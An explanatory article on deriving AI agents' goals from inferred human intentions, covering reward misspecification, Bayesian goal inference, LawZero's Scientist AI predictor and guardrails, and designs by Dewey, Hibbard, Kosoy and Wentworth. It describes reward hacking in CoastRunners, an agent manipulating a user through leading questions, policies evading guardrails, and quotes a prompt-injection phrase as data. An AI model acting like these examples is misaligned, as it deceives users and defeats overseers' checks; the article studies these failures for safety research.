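# Specifying an AI agent's goals from inferred human intentions

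## Rewards, intentions and posterior probabilities

An AI agent's designers usually fix its goals in advance, as a formula or program that scores what the agent does. Some researchers propose instead using a probabilistic model to estimate what people intend from what they say and do. The agent would then act on that estimate, taking its remaining uncertainty into account.

### Agents and reward functions

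In *If We Succeed* (2022), the computer scientist Stuart Russell defines an agent as "an entity that perceives and acts". This definition covers thermostats and corporations as well as robots. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing what to do next based on what it has observed. A chess program's policy, for example, maps each position to a move.

A reward function scores states or actions, and designers train or program an agent to maximise the score. In reinforcement learning, a standard training method, the agent tries out behaviour and receives scores, and an algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the expected total over time. Designers can write the reward function by hand. They can also train a neural network to predict how a human would rate behaviour and use its predictions as the score, as Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic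 Risks*.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known failure of a hand-written reward in the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most players understand that the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would track the aim of finishing, and they trained an agent to maximise it. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

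The learning itself had worked. Google DeepMind (2020) describes the points along the route as a shaping reward, a bonus for intermediate steps that is meant to make a task easier to learn. Here the bonus changed which policy was optimal, so that circling earned more reward than racing. A more capable learner would only have circled more efficiently. This kind of fault is called misspecification, a mismatch between what a formal goal or model contains and what its designers meant it to capture.

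An agent can also pursue the wrong goal even when its reward is right. Bengio and colleagues cite an agent that was rewarded only for collecting a coin in a video game. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When experimenters moved it, the agent ran past the coin to the end. This failure of learning is usually called goal misgeneralisation, and a better-written reward would not have prevented it.

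The boat's reward would be easy to fix, since a programmer could reward it for finishing. Russell argues that this kind of fix does not extend to the real world, where designers have very little chance of specifying an objective completely and correctly, although they can do so in an artificially defined environment such as a board game. Bengio and colleagues explain that a foolproof specification could require listing an exponentially large number of unacceptable behaviours. They compare the problem to tax law, where companies find ways to follow the letter of the law while defeating its purpose. They describe the equivalent in AI as "now commonplace".

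### Probabilities over goals

Someone who watched a few people play CoastRunners would soon guess the aim of the game, even without seeing the scoring rule. Bayesian inference makes such guesses explicit and assigns probabilities to them.

The robot in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) works alongside a person who walks from one task to another, and it tries to tell from the first few steps which task the person is heading for. Before the person moves, the robot has a prior, which is the probability it assigns to each possible goal in advance. For each goal it also has a likelihood: how probable the observed steps would be if that were the goal. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the results add up to one, gives the posterior, the probabilities assigned to the hypotheses after taking the evidence into account. Bayes'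 rule puts this in a line:

P(goal | behaviour) = P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal) / P(behaviour)

As an invented example, suppose a person is heading for either a shelf or a workbench, and the robot starts at 50 percent for each. A person heading for the shelf steps towards it 80 percent of the time, and a person heading for the workbench steps that way 20 percent of the time. After one step towards the shelf, the robot's posterior probability for the shelf is 80 percent, and after a second it is about 94 percent. If the robot had started at 10 percent for the shelf, because this person rarely goes there, the first step would have raised it to about 31 percent. When the hypotheses are about what a person wants or means, as here, the result is a goal posterior.

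The figures of 80 and 20 percent came from a human model, an assumption about how a person's goals and beliefs produce their behaviour and words, rather than from watching this person. *Goal Inference* assumes that people move roughly towards what they want, and one number sets how closely. If that number is zero, every movement is equally likely whatever the goal, so the robot learns nothing from watching the person. The prior also limits what the robot can learn, because a goal that starts with a probability of zero stays there however much evidence arrives, and so does one that nobody put on the list.

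The *Goal Inference* robot takes the most probable task in the posterior as the person's intent. In *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), the robot instead maintains a belief over all the possible intentions, weighs its rewards by that belief, and sometimes acts to learn more about what the person intends. The proposal to give agents inferred goals depends on this second approach, because a robot that keeps only its best guess again has one fixed goal and ignores the 6 or 20 percent chance that the guess is wrong.

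An intention is a latent variable, which a model cannot observe directly and infers to explain what it does observe. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who directs research at the nonprofit LawZero, said that some statements have a known answer, such as that a theorem holds, that a program printed a certain output or that somebody wrote a certain sentence. He described all other statements as latent. He named "what people actually want" as a topic where the data contain no ground truth, only things that people have said, which are often contradictory. For example, a diary can establish that its writer claimed to want a quiet life, but whether the writer did want one is a hypothesis that a model has to weigh against everything else on record.

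A programmer can list the goals and write the human model by hand for a workshop with two tasks, but not for everything people might want. More ambitious versions of the idea therefore rely on a world model, a learned model that predicts what happens, including what people do and say. Such a model could include theories about people's intentions as well as about physics. Bengio's essay *AI Scientists* suggests that it could even include an understanding of harm as a particular person would interpret it.

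Some designs use the model's knowledge through a predictor, a system that only returns probabilities for statements and pursues no goal of its own. Similarly, a weather forecast may put the chance of rain at 70 percent, but nothing in the calculation favours rain. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, compare a predictor to the laws of physics, which predict where an apple will fall regardless of who is sleeping underneath. One could ask a predictor how likely it is that a certain person wants the workbench cleared, but clearing it would take an agent.

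### What a person wants

"What a person wants" can mean at least three different things, and a posterior over one of them can be accurate while posteriors over the others are badly wrong.

*Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (2024) gives the example of a person organising a bedroom. Part of the person's plan is to put all the books into a box, so they ask a robot to hand over a particular book. The robot has to work out the plan from that request.

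The narrowest question about a speaker's intention is what they meant by the instruction, such as which of two books within reach they had in mind. In the traditional warning, King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, but he didn't mean to include his food or his daughter. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, calls the difference between what an instruction says and what the speaker means the instruction-intention gap. He thinks closing it may take a complete model of human language and interaction, including the culture and institutions that let people grasp implied meanings. The evidence is at least of a familiar kind, since it consists of words and the setting in which someone used them, and the agent can often ask the speaker what they meant.

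The person also has a goal behind the action, which is to get the books into the box and, ultimately, to have a tidy room. A robot that had worked this out could pass the next book without waiting for a request. The evidence for such goals is mostly behaviour, which is ambiguous in ways that are hard to resolve. Gabriel points out that any observed behaviour would be optimal under a large set of reward functions. Behaviour also provides little evidence about people's goals in situations they rarely face, such as emergencies, where getting the goal right may matter most.

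Finally, there is what the person would endorse on reflection. They might remember needing one of those books tomorrow, or decide that the clear-out was a way of avoiding other work. The gap between a person's goal and what they would endorse can be much wider. Gabriel lists addiction, ignorance of consequences, and preferences that people have lowered to fit a life of deprivation as causes. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of clicking a link, which may neither benefit the person nor reflect their values. An assistant that predicted a smoker's every cigarette would have an excellent model of the goal behind each action, but it might not have inferred that the smoker wished to quit.

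This last sense is the hardest to infer because people rarely do the kind of reflection it requires, so there is little record of it. A model has to estimate what someone would say under hypothetical conditions. Gabriel observes that this means applying a corrective filter to the preferences people actually show, and that the exercise is then no longer strictly empirical. Behaviour still provides some evidence. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, which makes the preferences informative about those values but a poor target in themselves.

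Gabriel's list also includes moral values and a person's objective interests. These are candidates for what an agent should serve, but they are not interpretations of what somebody wants.

### The proposal and the question it raises

The proposal treats the goal as a latent variable. A world model, learned from records of what people do and say, assigns probabilities to the goals that could explain those records. The agent receives this posterior over goals instead of a hand-written reward function, and it takes all the goals that remain plausible into account when choosing its actions. If an instruction has two reasonable readings and an action would be disastrous under one of them, the agent has reason not to take that action, even if the other reading is more probable. Bengio's Scientist AI, a design for a predictor without goals, is one possible source of the probabilities. Two lines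 of research had formalized the general idea well before Scientist AI.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from the behaviour of someone assumed to be pursuing it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning learns behaviour from rewards. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) set out methods for IRL.

An assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is a model in which a person and a machine share one reward function that only the person knows. Unlike in IRL, the person takes the machine into account when acting and may, for instance, do something just to show it what they want.

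The hope is that doubt about the goal will make an agent defer, meaning that it lets a person decide, correct it or switch it off when it could have acted alone. An agent with a goal posterior can treat a person's interference as evidence about the goal, whereas an agent with a fixed reward treats it as an obstacle. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without telling it which house they had in mind. In one case it built the walls too high, but when the person broke one of the surplus blocks, it inferred the right height and removed the rest. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* argues more generally that a machine that is uncertain about human preferences has a non-negative incentive to let people switch it off.

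Inferring intentions may only move the misspecification from the reward to the likelihood, which is the robot's model of how people act given what they want. In the workshop example, suppose the person wants the workbench but has to walk around a ladder, which takes them two steps towards the shelf. If the robot's model leaves out detours, the robot can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still arrive at 94 percent for the shelf. At that level of confidence, it has little reason to ask the person what they want.

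Advocates of the approach accept that this can happen. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) state that even the ideal posterior, which their predictor would approximate, can be mistaken because of misspecification, too little data or a bad prior. Laidlaw and colleagues regard an accurate human model as essential and warn that an assistant which misreads how people communicate could perform poorly with real people. In 2016, OpenAI noted a version of this problem with one remedy it considered for the boat, which was to let the agent infer a "common sense" reward from many similar games. An agent might learn from racing games that leaving the road carries little penalty, then apply that lesson where the stakes were higher.

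The agent must also still be able to reduce its uncertainty. Russell notes that if no further evidence about the goal can arrive, the agent may as well average the candidate rewards into one and maximise that, which makes it a fixed-goal agent again. Deference therefore requires both a posterior that still gives the true goal some probability and a person whose next word or action could change that posterior. In the workshop, the person is present and could call out, but the robot would barely update on what they said.

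## How an honest predictor could supply an agent's goals

Scientist AI, the predictor, could supply the probabilities from which an agent takes its goals. LawZero has published a detailed account of the predictor, while Bengio has described the agent mainly in talks and interviews.

Suppose Maria, who manages a small engineering firm, asks an AI agent with access to the firm's files to "clear out the old bridge files." The firm has also given the agent a standing rule never to destroy records the firm needs. The agent has to work out whether Maria wants the files deleted or just moved out of her way, and which records count as needed.

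### Separating what people write from what is true

Language models first learn by predicting the next word of ordinary text. Fornasiere and colleagues see two problems with this. People write for purposes such as persuading or entertaining, so a model that predicts their words also learns how people pursue goals through language. Much of what people write is also false. LawZero's remedy is contextualization, which rewrites the training text before learning starts.

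The rewriting treats direct measurements, program outputs and proven mathematical results as factual observations. It turns everything else into a communication act, a record that a certain source said something at a certain time and place. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that if the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, a model trained on the rewritten data would only learn more about the people who make such claims.

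The system would record as true that Maria wrote her message on Friday afternoon, since the message itself is a request and cannot be true or false. It would treat a hostile instruction hidden in one of the bridge files the same way. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that the words "ignore all previous instructions" would register only as something that somebody wrote. Maria's request also has no authority of its own in this format, so somebody has to specify, outside the predictor, that the agent works for her.

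In their 2026 safety paper, Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for contextualization but do not provide a finished algorithm.

### Estimating what someone wants

The next step is to train the predictor, a neural network whose target is a posterior:

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

Here y is the statement, x is the context and D_n is the dataset of n rewritten records. P_0 is the prior, which favours models of the world with short descriptions. Q is the trained network, and Bengio and colleagues require a training loss that reaches zero only when Q matches P_n on every query. They call the network "honest" if its answers depend on the prior, the data and the available models, and never on the effects those answers would have.

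The predictor could assess statements that no record settles, such as "Maria wants the files deleted." A component called the Explainer helps by proposing unobserved statements that might account for a record, and the predictor assigns them probabilities. When the record is a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its proposals. If someone says the Earth is flat, the predictor has to give a probability that the Earth is flat, alongside other explanations, such as that the speaker belongs to a group that believes it.

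This rule helps less with requests. Maria claimed nothing, so her intention enters the calculation only if the Explainer proposes it. Bengio and colleagues (2025) give an author's intentions as an example of a cause behind a text, but they prefer to let the system discover such causes rather than list them in advance. The 2026 paper gives a reason to expect the system to discover them. Explanations that refer to the world, including people's mental states, should predict text better than those that refer only to other text. The paper presents this as an assumption that engineers should test in any system they build.

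Suppose the predictor gives a 70 percent probability that Maria wants the files deleted and a 30 percent probability that she wants them archived. Nobody can check these figures directly against what Maria wants. However, "the posterior probability that Maria wants deletion is below 80 percent" is a mathematical claim whose truth is determined by the prior and the data. Bengio and colleagues use claims of this kind to extend their accuracy argument to things that nobody can observe, including intentions. With enough computation, the predictor should get the posterior right. It would then be accurate about what the evidence supports, though Maria might still want something else.

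Training must also give the predictor no reason to influence events. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict its World Cup result. The player could predict a defeat and then lose on purpose. Similarly, a system rewarded for correctly forecasting what people want might do better by making their wants simpler.

To prevent this, the design requires consequence invariance, which means that no training signal may depend on the effects of the predictor's answers. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset. If Maria later complains about what happened to her files, her complaint can be added to the dataset for a future training run, but it cannot affect the current run. The predictor can still forecast the consequences of an answer when someone asks.

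The formal definition uses relabellings of the future, written σ, that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. A consequence-invariant predictor gives the same answer before and after any such relabelling:

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that moves one step up or down at a time, where the published prediction itself affects the odds. Swapping up and down is a valid relabelling here, so a consequence-invariant predictor cannot steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would also have to steer it equally hard towards −5. It could still steer the number towards zero, which the swap leaves unchanged. A network in training will make lopsided errors, so Bengio and colleagues impose the condition on the training process and not on each network it produces. They concede that the condition is hard to verify from a system's behaviour.

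### Several readings of one rule

The firm's rule is as ambiguous as Maria's request. "Records the firm needs" could mean only records for current work, or also records that a court might ask for. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed a check for such cases. The system generates plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimates the probability that an action violates at least one of them, and rejects the action if that probability is too high.

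Suppose the predictor gives the narrow reading of the firm's rule 80 percent and the broad reading 20 percent. Deleting the files has a 5 percent chance of breaking the rule on the narrow reading and an 80 percent chance on the broad one. The chance of violating at least one reading is then at least 80 percent. Weighting each reading by its probability gives a much lower figure:

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.20

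Bengio's description in the 80,000 Hours interview is closer to the weighted version. He said that when a statement about harm has several interpretations, the predictor's answer moves away from 0 and 1, and the system will probably reject the request. The weighted version and the 2025 rule can give different results. If the broad reading had a probability of 2 percent, it would add less than two percentage points to the weighted figure, but it could still block the deletion under the 2025 rule if 2 percent counted as plausible.

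Working in ordinary language avoids the need to define harm with a formula. Other attempts to make AI safe by design that aim for complete proof need a formula that returns 1 when harm occurs and 0 otherwise. Bengio thinks such a formula is essentially impossible to write where people and society are involved.

The interpretation check still requires the intended reading to be on the list. The 2026 paper calls this requirement semantic coverage, meaning that the predictor must not confidently exclude the intended reading unless the data logically rule it out. The paper assumes that enough data and computation will ensure this, partly because existing language models already handle meaning well. If the predictor gave the broad reading no weight, deletion would appear to carry a 5 percent risk, and the check would not detect the mistake.

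### From predictions to actions

The 2025 paper presented Scientist AI mainly as an alternative to agents. Bengio and colleagues proposed that it could also help people design safe superintelligent agents, but they did not explain how to specify those agents' goals. They left for future research whether an assuredly safe superintelligent agent is possible and, if so, how to build one. They suggested in passing that "a Scientist AI turned into an agent" might be a good starting point. They also warned that asking the system for plans could bring back some of the dangers of reward maximisation, because a search for a plan that satisfies both a difficult goal and a safety rule may find a loophole in the rule.

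Bengio, in *Introducing LawZero*, described the design of safe agents as something he aimed to explore. In a talk that November, Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, told a questioner that he had plans for such agents but left the details for later. He gave a fuller outline in the 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Once an honest predictor exists, he said, one can ask it how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal:

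P(user's goal and safety goal both achieved | action, context)

An agent could ask this about each available action and use the answers to choose. Suppose that each action satisfies Maria only if it is the one she wants. Deletion has a 70 percent chance of being what she wants and an 80 percent chance of respecting the firm's rule. If the two are independent, the probability of both is 56 percent. Archiving almost certainly respects the rule but has only a 30 percent chance of being what she wants, so the agent would favour deletion.

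Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, pointed out that critics had once treated this easy conversion into an agent as a flaw in the plan. Bengio agreed that the agent would work roughly that way and said the aim was to keep the predictor's safety properties during the conversion.

The predictor still has no goals in this arrangement. The agent's goal comes from the scaffold, the ordinary code that determines which questions to ask and what to do with the answers. LawZero prefers to put agency in the scaffold because people can inspect its code.

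However, the scaffold would need unusually free access to the predictor. To prevent misuse, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that the public should not be able to ask Scientist AI about the behaviour of agents, including people. An agent that infers its goals has to ask such questions, for instance what Maria would do if she found the files archived.

Before the agent acts, a guardrail estimates the harm. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues define this check for predictions, comparing the probability of a harmful event H if the system releases an answer with its probability if the system withholds the answer:

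Δ = max(0, logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold))

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. The scaffold withholds the answer if Δ reaches a threshold that people have set. For Maria's files, the comparison would be between deleting them and leaving them alone. If leaving them alone has a 1 percent chance of losing a needed record, perhaps through a disk failure, deletion raises the odds of loss from 1:99 to 1:4, or about 25-fold. A guardrail that allowed no more than a tenfold increase would block the deletion, even though the agent preferred it. The agent could then archive the files or ask Maria.

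The comparison works here because leaving the files alone is fairly safe. It would work less well if Maria had asked the agent to close a leaking valve. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that withholding an action can also be risky and that an agent needs a cautious default action for such cases.

The paper *AI Safety* (September 2026) gives the predictor this supervisory role. In its example, an agentic scaffold proposes installing a software patch, and the predictor estimates the likely benefits, harms and uncertainty before anything runs.

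Bengio thinks a guardrail will not be enough if someone else trains the policy. A clever policy could find actions that the guardrail misclassifies, much as people find jailbreaks for current models. For instance, Maria's agent might find a series of file moves that destroys the records but that the guardrail classifies as archiving. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio called the fully adversarial case "hopeless" because no guardrail will ever be perfect.

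His solution is to train the policy and the guardrail together as one network that answers both kinds of question. The network would also estimate how reliable its answers are, and the training would keep the policy from optimising hard where the guardrail is uncertain.

This joint training is the least developed part of the proposal, and it is hard to reconcile with consequence invariance. The safety argument for the predictor requires a training process that never selects answers for their effects, but a policy is useful because it selects actions for their effects. Bengio answered in the interview that the network could learn a policy as a set of conditional probabilities, without reinforcement learning, from records of what any agent did and what happened next. The 2026 paper warns that training the predictor through live interaction and feedback would bring back the pressures that the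 design is meant to exclude. The paper does not cover agents built on the predictor, so its theorem does not establish whether joint training would preserve the predictor's safety.

### What the 2026 bound covers

In the interview, Bengio said that the predictor and the agentic version would each have an exponentially small probability of achieving a goal that was both challenging and harmful. The theorem that LawZero announced in July in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) covers only the predictor.

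The theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues first choose a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a set amount, compared with a system that never answers. At every step of training, the probability of having a dangerous predictor satisfies

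P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group when randomly initialised networks are grouped by training loss. C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase that share. If at most one network in a billion were dangerous in any group, and training could raise the share at most a thousandfold, the probability of a dangerous network would be at most one in a million.

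The proof takes a few lines of algebra, so the strength of the result depends on the argument that both quantities are small. The argument for R_shell being small is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. The paper's example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 messages for each of 100 users. If 1 percent of networks made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. The paper stresses that this is an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence.

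The case for C_bad rests on consequence invariance. Training that never rewards a network for what its answers cause does not directly push it towards dangerous answers, although the network might still favour them by coincidence. Nobody can compute C_bad or R_shell directly. Researchers could disprove a claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous networks with similar losses, but failing to find any would not confirm it.

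The theorem also measures danger by the model's posterior, not by what would really happen. This is the most important limit for Maria's firm. Suppose the data contain thousands of messages in which "clear out" meant delete, and nothing about a lawsuit over the bridge. The posterior might then put the risk of deleting the files at 1 percent even though a court is about to demand them. A predictor that matched this posterior perfectly would allow the deletion, and the theorem would not count it as dangerous. The authors state that the theorem does not settle whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards.

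The argument about rarity also doesn't cover mistakes of this kind. A predictor that departs from the posterior has to make many separate errors that happen to fit together. But if the posterior itself is wrong about what people mean by a common phrase, the same error will recur for every user who writes it, without any coordination.

Even a perfect match to the posterior is not quite enough for safety as the paper defines it. The guarded system must also stay below the risk limit over its whole period of use, because many releases that look acceptable individually could together cause harm. The theorem also doesn't cover misuse, hostile queries, or honest mistakes from too little data or computation.

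### Whether a hidden belief about intentions can be elicited

A deeper objection is that the predictor might contain the right answer about Maria without reporting it. Paul Christiano and colleagues described this problem in 2021 as eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). A network trained on example answers, which mostly show what people say, may learn to report what a person would say even when it internally represents something more accurate. Training cannot easily correct this, because nobody has labels for the more accurate answers.

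The network might internally represent that Maria wants a backup of her files kept, because everything she has done before suggests this. When asked what she wants, it might instead answer as a typical colleague would after reading her message, and say that she wants everything deleted.

Bengio's reply begins with contextualization, which means that the training data mark facts and communication acts differently. A user can therefore ask in the factual format whether Maria wants deletion, rather than what somebody would say about it. The unobserved statements are also in ordinary language, so the network can interpret a new question using what it has learned about words elsewhere. In the original ELK problem, by contrast, the internal variables have no names, and nobody knows where in the network to look for them.

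Bengio does not claim that this solves the problem. In his 2025 talk, he argued for a weaker property that he considers sufficient for safety. Given enough data and computation, the predictor may answer "unknown" when it could have worked out the truth, but people can trust it when it expresses high confidence that something is true or false. A guardrail can deal with missing knowledge by refusing to act. But when the predictor answers "unknown", an agent that serves Maria may be unable to do what she wants, even if the network contains the information it needs.

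The 2026 paper adds that the Explainer's statements must improve the predictions, so an explanation that only sounds good should raise the training loss. Bengio and colleagues accept that some internal representations may not be expressible in language and could stay hidden. They argue that their theorem does not need a full solution to ELK, because a hidden process that caused serious harm would still have to produce the coordinated errors they expect to be rare.

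That defence is weaker for intentions than for hidden goals. A network might predict what people would say Maria wants instead of what she wants. Such a network would have no harmful aim and might make only small errors, but it would give the agent the wrong goal.

Wiblin raised a related doubt in the 80,000 Hours interview. The verified facts in the training data would come mainly from mathematics, computing and the hard sciences, and he could imagine the distinction between fact and claim either carrying over well to psychology or "completely falling apart". Bengio replied that the network would probably err by being underconfident, giving probabilities far from 0 and 1, which he considers the right behaviour when the evidence is thin. He said the verified facts mainly teach the network the factual format, which it would then apply to statements about people.

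Another possible failure is that the format carries over but the meaning changes. When an audience member at the 2025 talk asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio named this problem. He said he had arguments against such drift but could not completely rule it out, and he suggested tests that compare how the predictor and an ordinary language model use words.

No full-scale Scientist AI exists on which to run such tests. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero planned to train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, from scratch and to fine-tune larger existing ones. Fine-tuning is much cheaper, but the mathematical guarantees require training from scratch.

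The 2026 paper proposes checking whether answers stay the same across paraphrases and translations, and whether the network treats "X is true" differently from "someone said X". These tests would catch a predictor that used words inconsistently, but would be less likely to catch one that always took "what Maria wants" to mean what a well-informed colleague would say she wants, because its answers could stay the same across every paraphrase. Her later behaviour would be better evidence, for example if she went looking for a file the agent had deleted.

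## Other designs that take goals from a learned model of people

More than a decade before Scientist AI, researchers proposed taking an agent's goals from a learned model of people. Some of their designs try to infer a complete utility function, which scores whole courses of events by how good they are. Others look for a single concept, such as human flourishing, inside an already trained neural network.

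### Averaging over possible utility functions

Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, was responding to a problem with reinforcement learning. An agent that maximises a reward signal has a reason to change its surroundings so that the signal goes up, whether or not its designers wanted that. Dewey's alternative, the value learner, has no reward signal. Its designers supply a pool of candidate utility functions and a rule for what counts as evidence for each. The agent then takes the action with the highest value of

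Σ_h P(h | past, action) × Σ_U P(U | h) × U(h)

Here h is a complete history of what the agent does and observes, and U is one of the candidates. The agent scores each possible history under every candidate, weights each score by how probable that candidate would be at the end of the history, and averages over the histories.

Because the formula uses the posterior the agent will have later, it rewards gathering evidence about the goal, but it can also reward tampering with that evidence. Suppose Maria's agent thinks there is a 70 percent chance that she wants the bridge files deleted and a 30 percent chance that she wants them archived. Archiving scores 1 if she wants the files archived, but deletion scores only 0.5 if she wants them deleted, because the agent cannot reach the backups. If it asks a neutral question and she answers truthfully, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65.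 If it asks "You'd rather keep those safe, wouldn't you?", she will say yes 95 percent of the time. An agent that took her answer at face value would expect to score about 0.98, so it would ask the leading question.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, found that this kind of manipulation is fully solvable for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions. In Maria's case, correct Bayesian updating is enough. An agent that understood the effect of its question would know that she was likely to say yes whatever she wanted, so her answer would barely change its estimate of what she wanted. Armstrong cautions that this class of agents may be too narrow.

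Dewey's formula leaves the designers to choose the pool of candidates and the rule for evidence, which is most of the difficulty. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that behaviour reveals only some of what a person values, so a machine should also infer values from other values. If Maria keeps contracts because she wants to be answerable to her clients, she probably also wants to keep the emails that explain them, even if she has never had to decide whether to keep them. The paper argues that simple utility functions have obscured these connections because they represent what someone values but not the reasons that link one value to another.

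### Asking simulated people

In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard (2012) argued that learning human values accurately takes a powerful AI, but that a powerful AI is safe only if it already knows those values. He therefore proposed splitting the work between two agents, one that only learns and one that acts.

The learning agent needs records of how people respond to an AI's actions, but it must not act itself. Many separate AI systems of roughly human ability therefore talk to people and act in the world while the learning agent observes. It then reports the program q that best explains the record:

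model = the q that maximises P(record | q) × 4^(−length of q in bits)

Hibbard proved that this agent would report its model accurately and do nothing else. The record is complete before the calculation starts, so no effect of the report could improve the result. Scientist AI relies on a fixed dataset for a similar reason.

This agent, unlike Dewey's value learner, keeps only the most probable model, much as the *Goal Inference* robot kept only the most probable task. But the model is a program that contains chance events, so the agent is still somewhat uncertain about people's hidden states.

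The acting agent gets its goal from the ratings of simulated people. For each future it considers, a simulated version of every person explores that future and rates it between 0 and 1. A simulated Maria, for example, might explore and rate an office without the bridge files. The agent then averages the ratings, giving extra weight to improvements for people whose ratings are low.

The simulated people have the values they held when the acting agent started. If the agent used their later values, it could raise its score by making people easier to satisfy. The list of people is also fixed, so the agent gains nothing by creating new people who are easily pleased. But fixed values go out of date, and the list leaves out anyone born later. Hibbard suggested updating both periodically, but he acknowledged that this could bring new risks, and existing proofs that agents preserve their utility functions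 would not apply.

Hibbard could not prove that the acting agent would avoid all unintended behaviour, but he argued that it would at least not cause human extinction, because every sane person would rate that future close to zero. This is plausible for an obvious harm, but a short tour of a future could easily leave out a slow or distant one. He also conceded that picturing a future differs from living in it, and that human values do not meet the mathematical conditions for a utility function.

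Hibbard (2019) recalled in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* that the paper won a prize for the best AI safety paper at its conference but was then largely forgotten. He saw the similar ideas in Russell's book *Human Compatible* as a form of vindication.

### Working out who built the machine

Hibbard's design requires its designers to list the people whose values count. In 2022, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), a design that would identify those people by calculation.

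PreDCA starts from hypotheses about the whole universe, covering both physical events and the outputs of computer programs. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* develops a mathematical operation that determines, roughly, which programs the universe is running under such a hypothesis. PreDCA treats people as programs of this kind. It then looks for precursors, which are agents that could have prevented the AI from existing by acting differently.

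Maria's agent has many precursors, including the programmers who built it and their grandparents. To single out the user, Kosoy suggested choosing the precursor with the closest causal contact with the AI, such as the person who sees every symbol it displays.

PreDCA infers a precursor's utility function from how well their behaviour serves it:

P(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / P(a random policy does at least as well under U)

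K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U. The formula therefore favours simple goals that the person achieves much better than chance. Suppose "keep the office tidy" takes 10 bits to describe, and one random policy in a thousand would keep it as tidy as Maria does. "Keep the office tidy except on alternate Tuesdays" takes 30 bits, and one random policy in a million would match her. The extra 20 bits make the Tuesday version about a million times less probable, but its better fit makes it only a thousand times more probable, so the simpler goal comes out about a thousand times as probable.

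The penalty for length is meant to rule out trivial goals such as "do exactly what Maria does", which fits her behaviour perfectly. The penalty may fail if she lives a long time. Specifying the trivial goal requires a description of her brain, which takes a fixed number of bits, but every further action makes it less likely that a random policy would match her exactly. If the calculation treats all sequences of actions as equally likely, the trivial goal could eventually score best.

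In some hypotheses, the AI lives in a simulation run by something that wants to mislead it. To exclude these, PreDCA discards any hypothesis with a precursor that is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. It then combines the utility functions of the human precursors and acts on the result. Like Hibbard's design, it uses the values people had before the AI could influence them.

*A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* questions whether the method correctly identifies which programs are running. For example, one program might search for a contradiction in a set of axioms while another tries to show there is none. If one succeeds, the other must fail, so a universe that runs only one of them still contains information about the other's output. PreDCA could therefore conclude that a program is running when it isn't. The critique also points out that the framework lets the AI place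 only positive value on computations, although people would not want some computations to happen, such as those that involve suffering.

A broader concern in the critique is that PreDCA would commit the AI long-term to a utility function inferred from messy human behaviour, including biases that a whole civilisation shares. Kosoy has acknowledged that she has no concrete plan for classifying precursors well enough. She has also noted that, once the AI was confident, it would defer to its users only as far as the inferred utility function required.

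### Pointing a trained network at one of its own concepts

The designs by Dewey, Hibbard and Kosoy are mathematical idealisations, and nobody has built them at scale. The alignment researcher John Wentworth started instead from an already trained network, and proposed in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) to "just retarget the search".

The proposal assumes that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and that the network contains a general search process, which can find a plan for any target it is given. According to the hypothesis, different minds learning about the same world end up with largely the same concepts, so the network should have something close to the human concept of what a user intends. Researchers would use interpretability tools, which help people understand a network's internal activity, to find this concept and the search process, then make the concept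 the target of the search. Wentworth guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express in a network's own terms than "human values".

If this worked, it would prevent failures like that of the agent that ran past the coin, which learned the wrong goal from the right reward. Somebody would still have to choose the target. Wentworth does not consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

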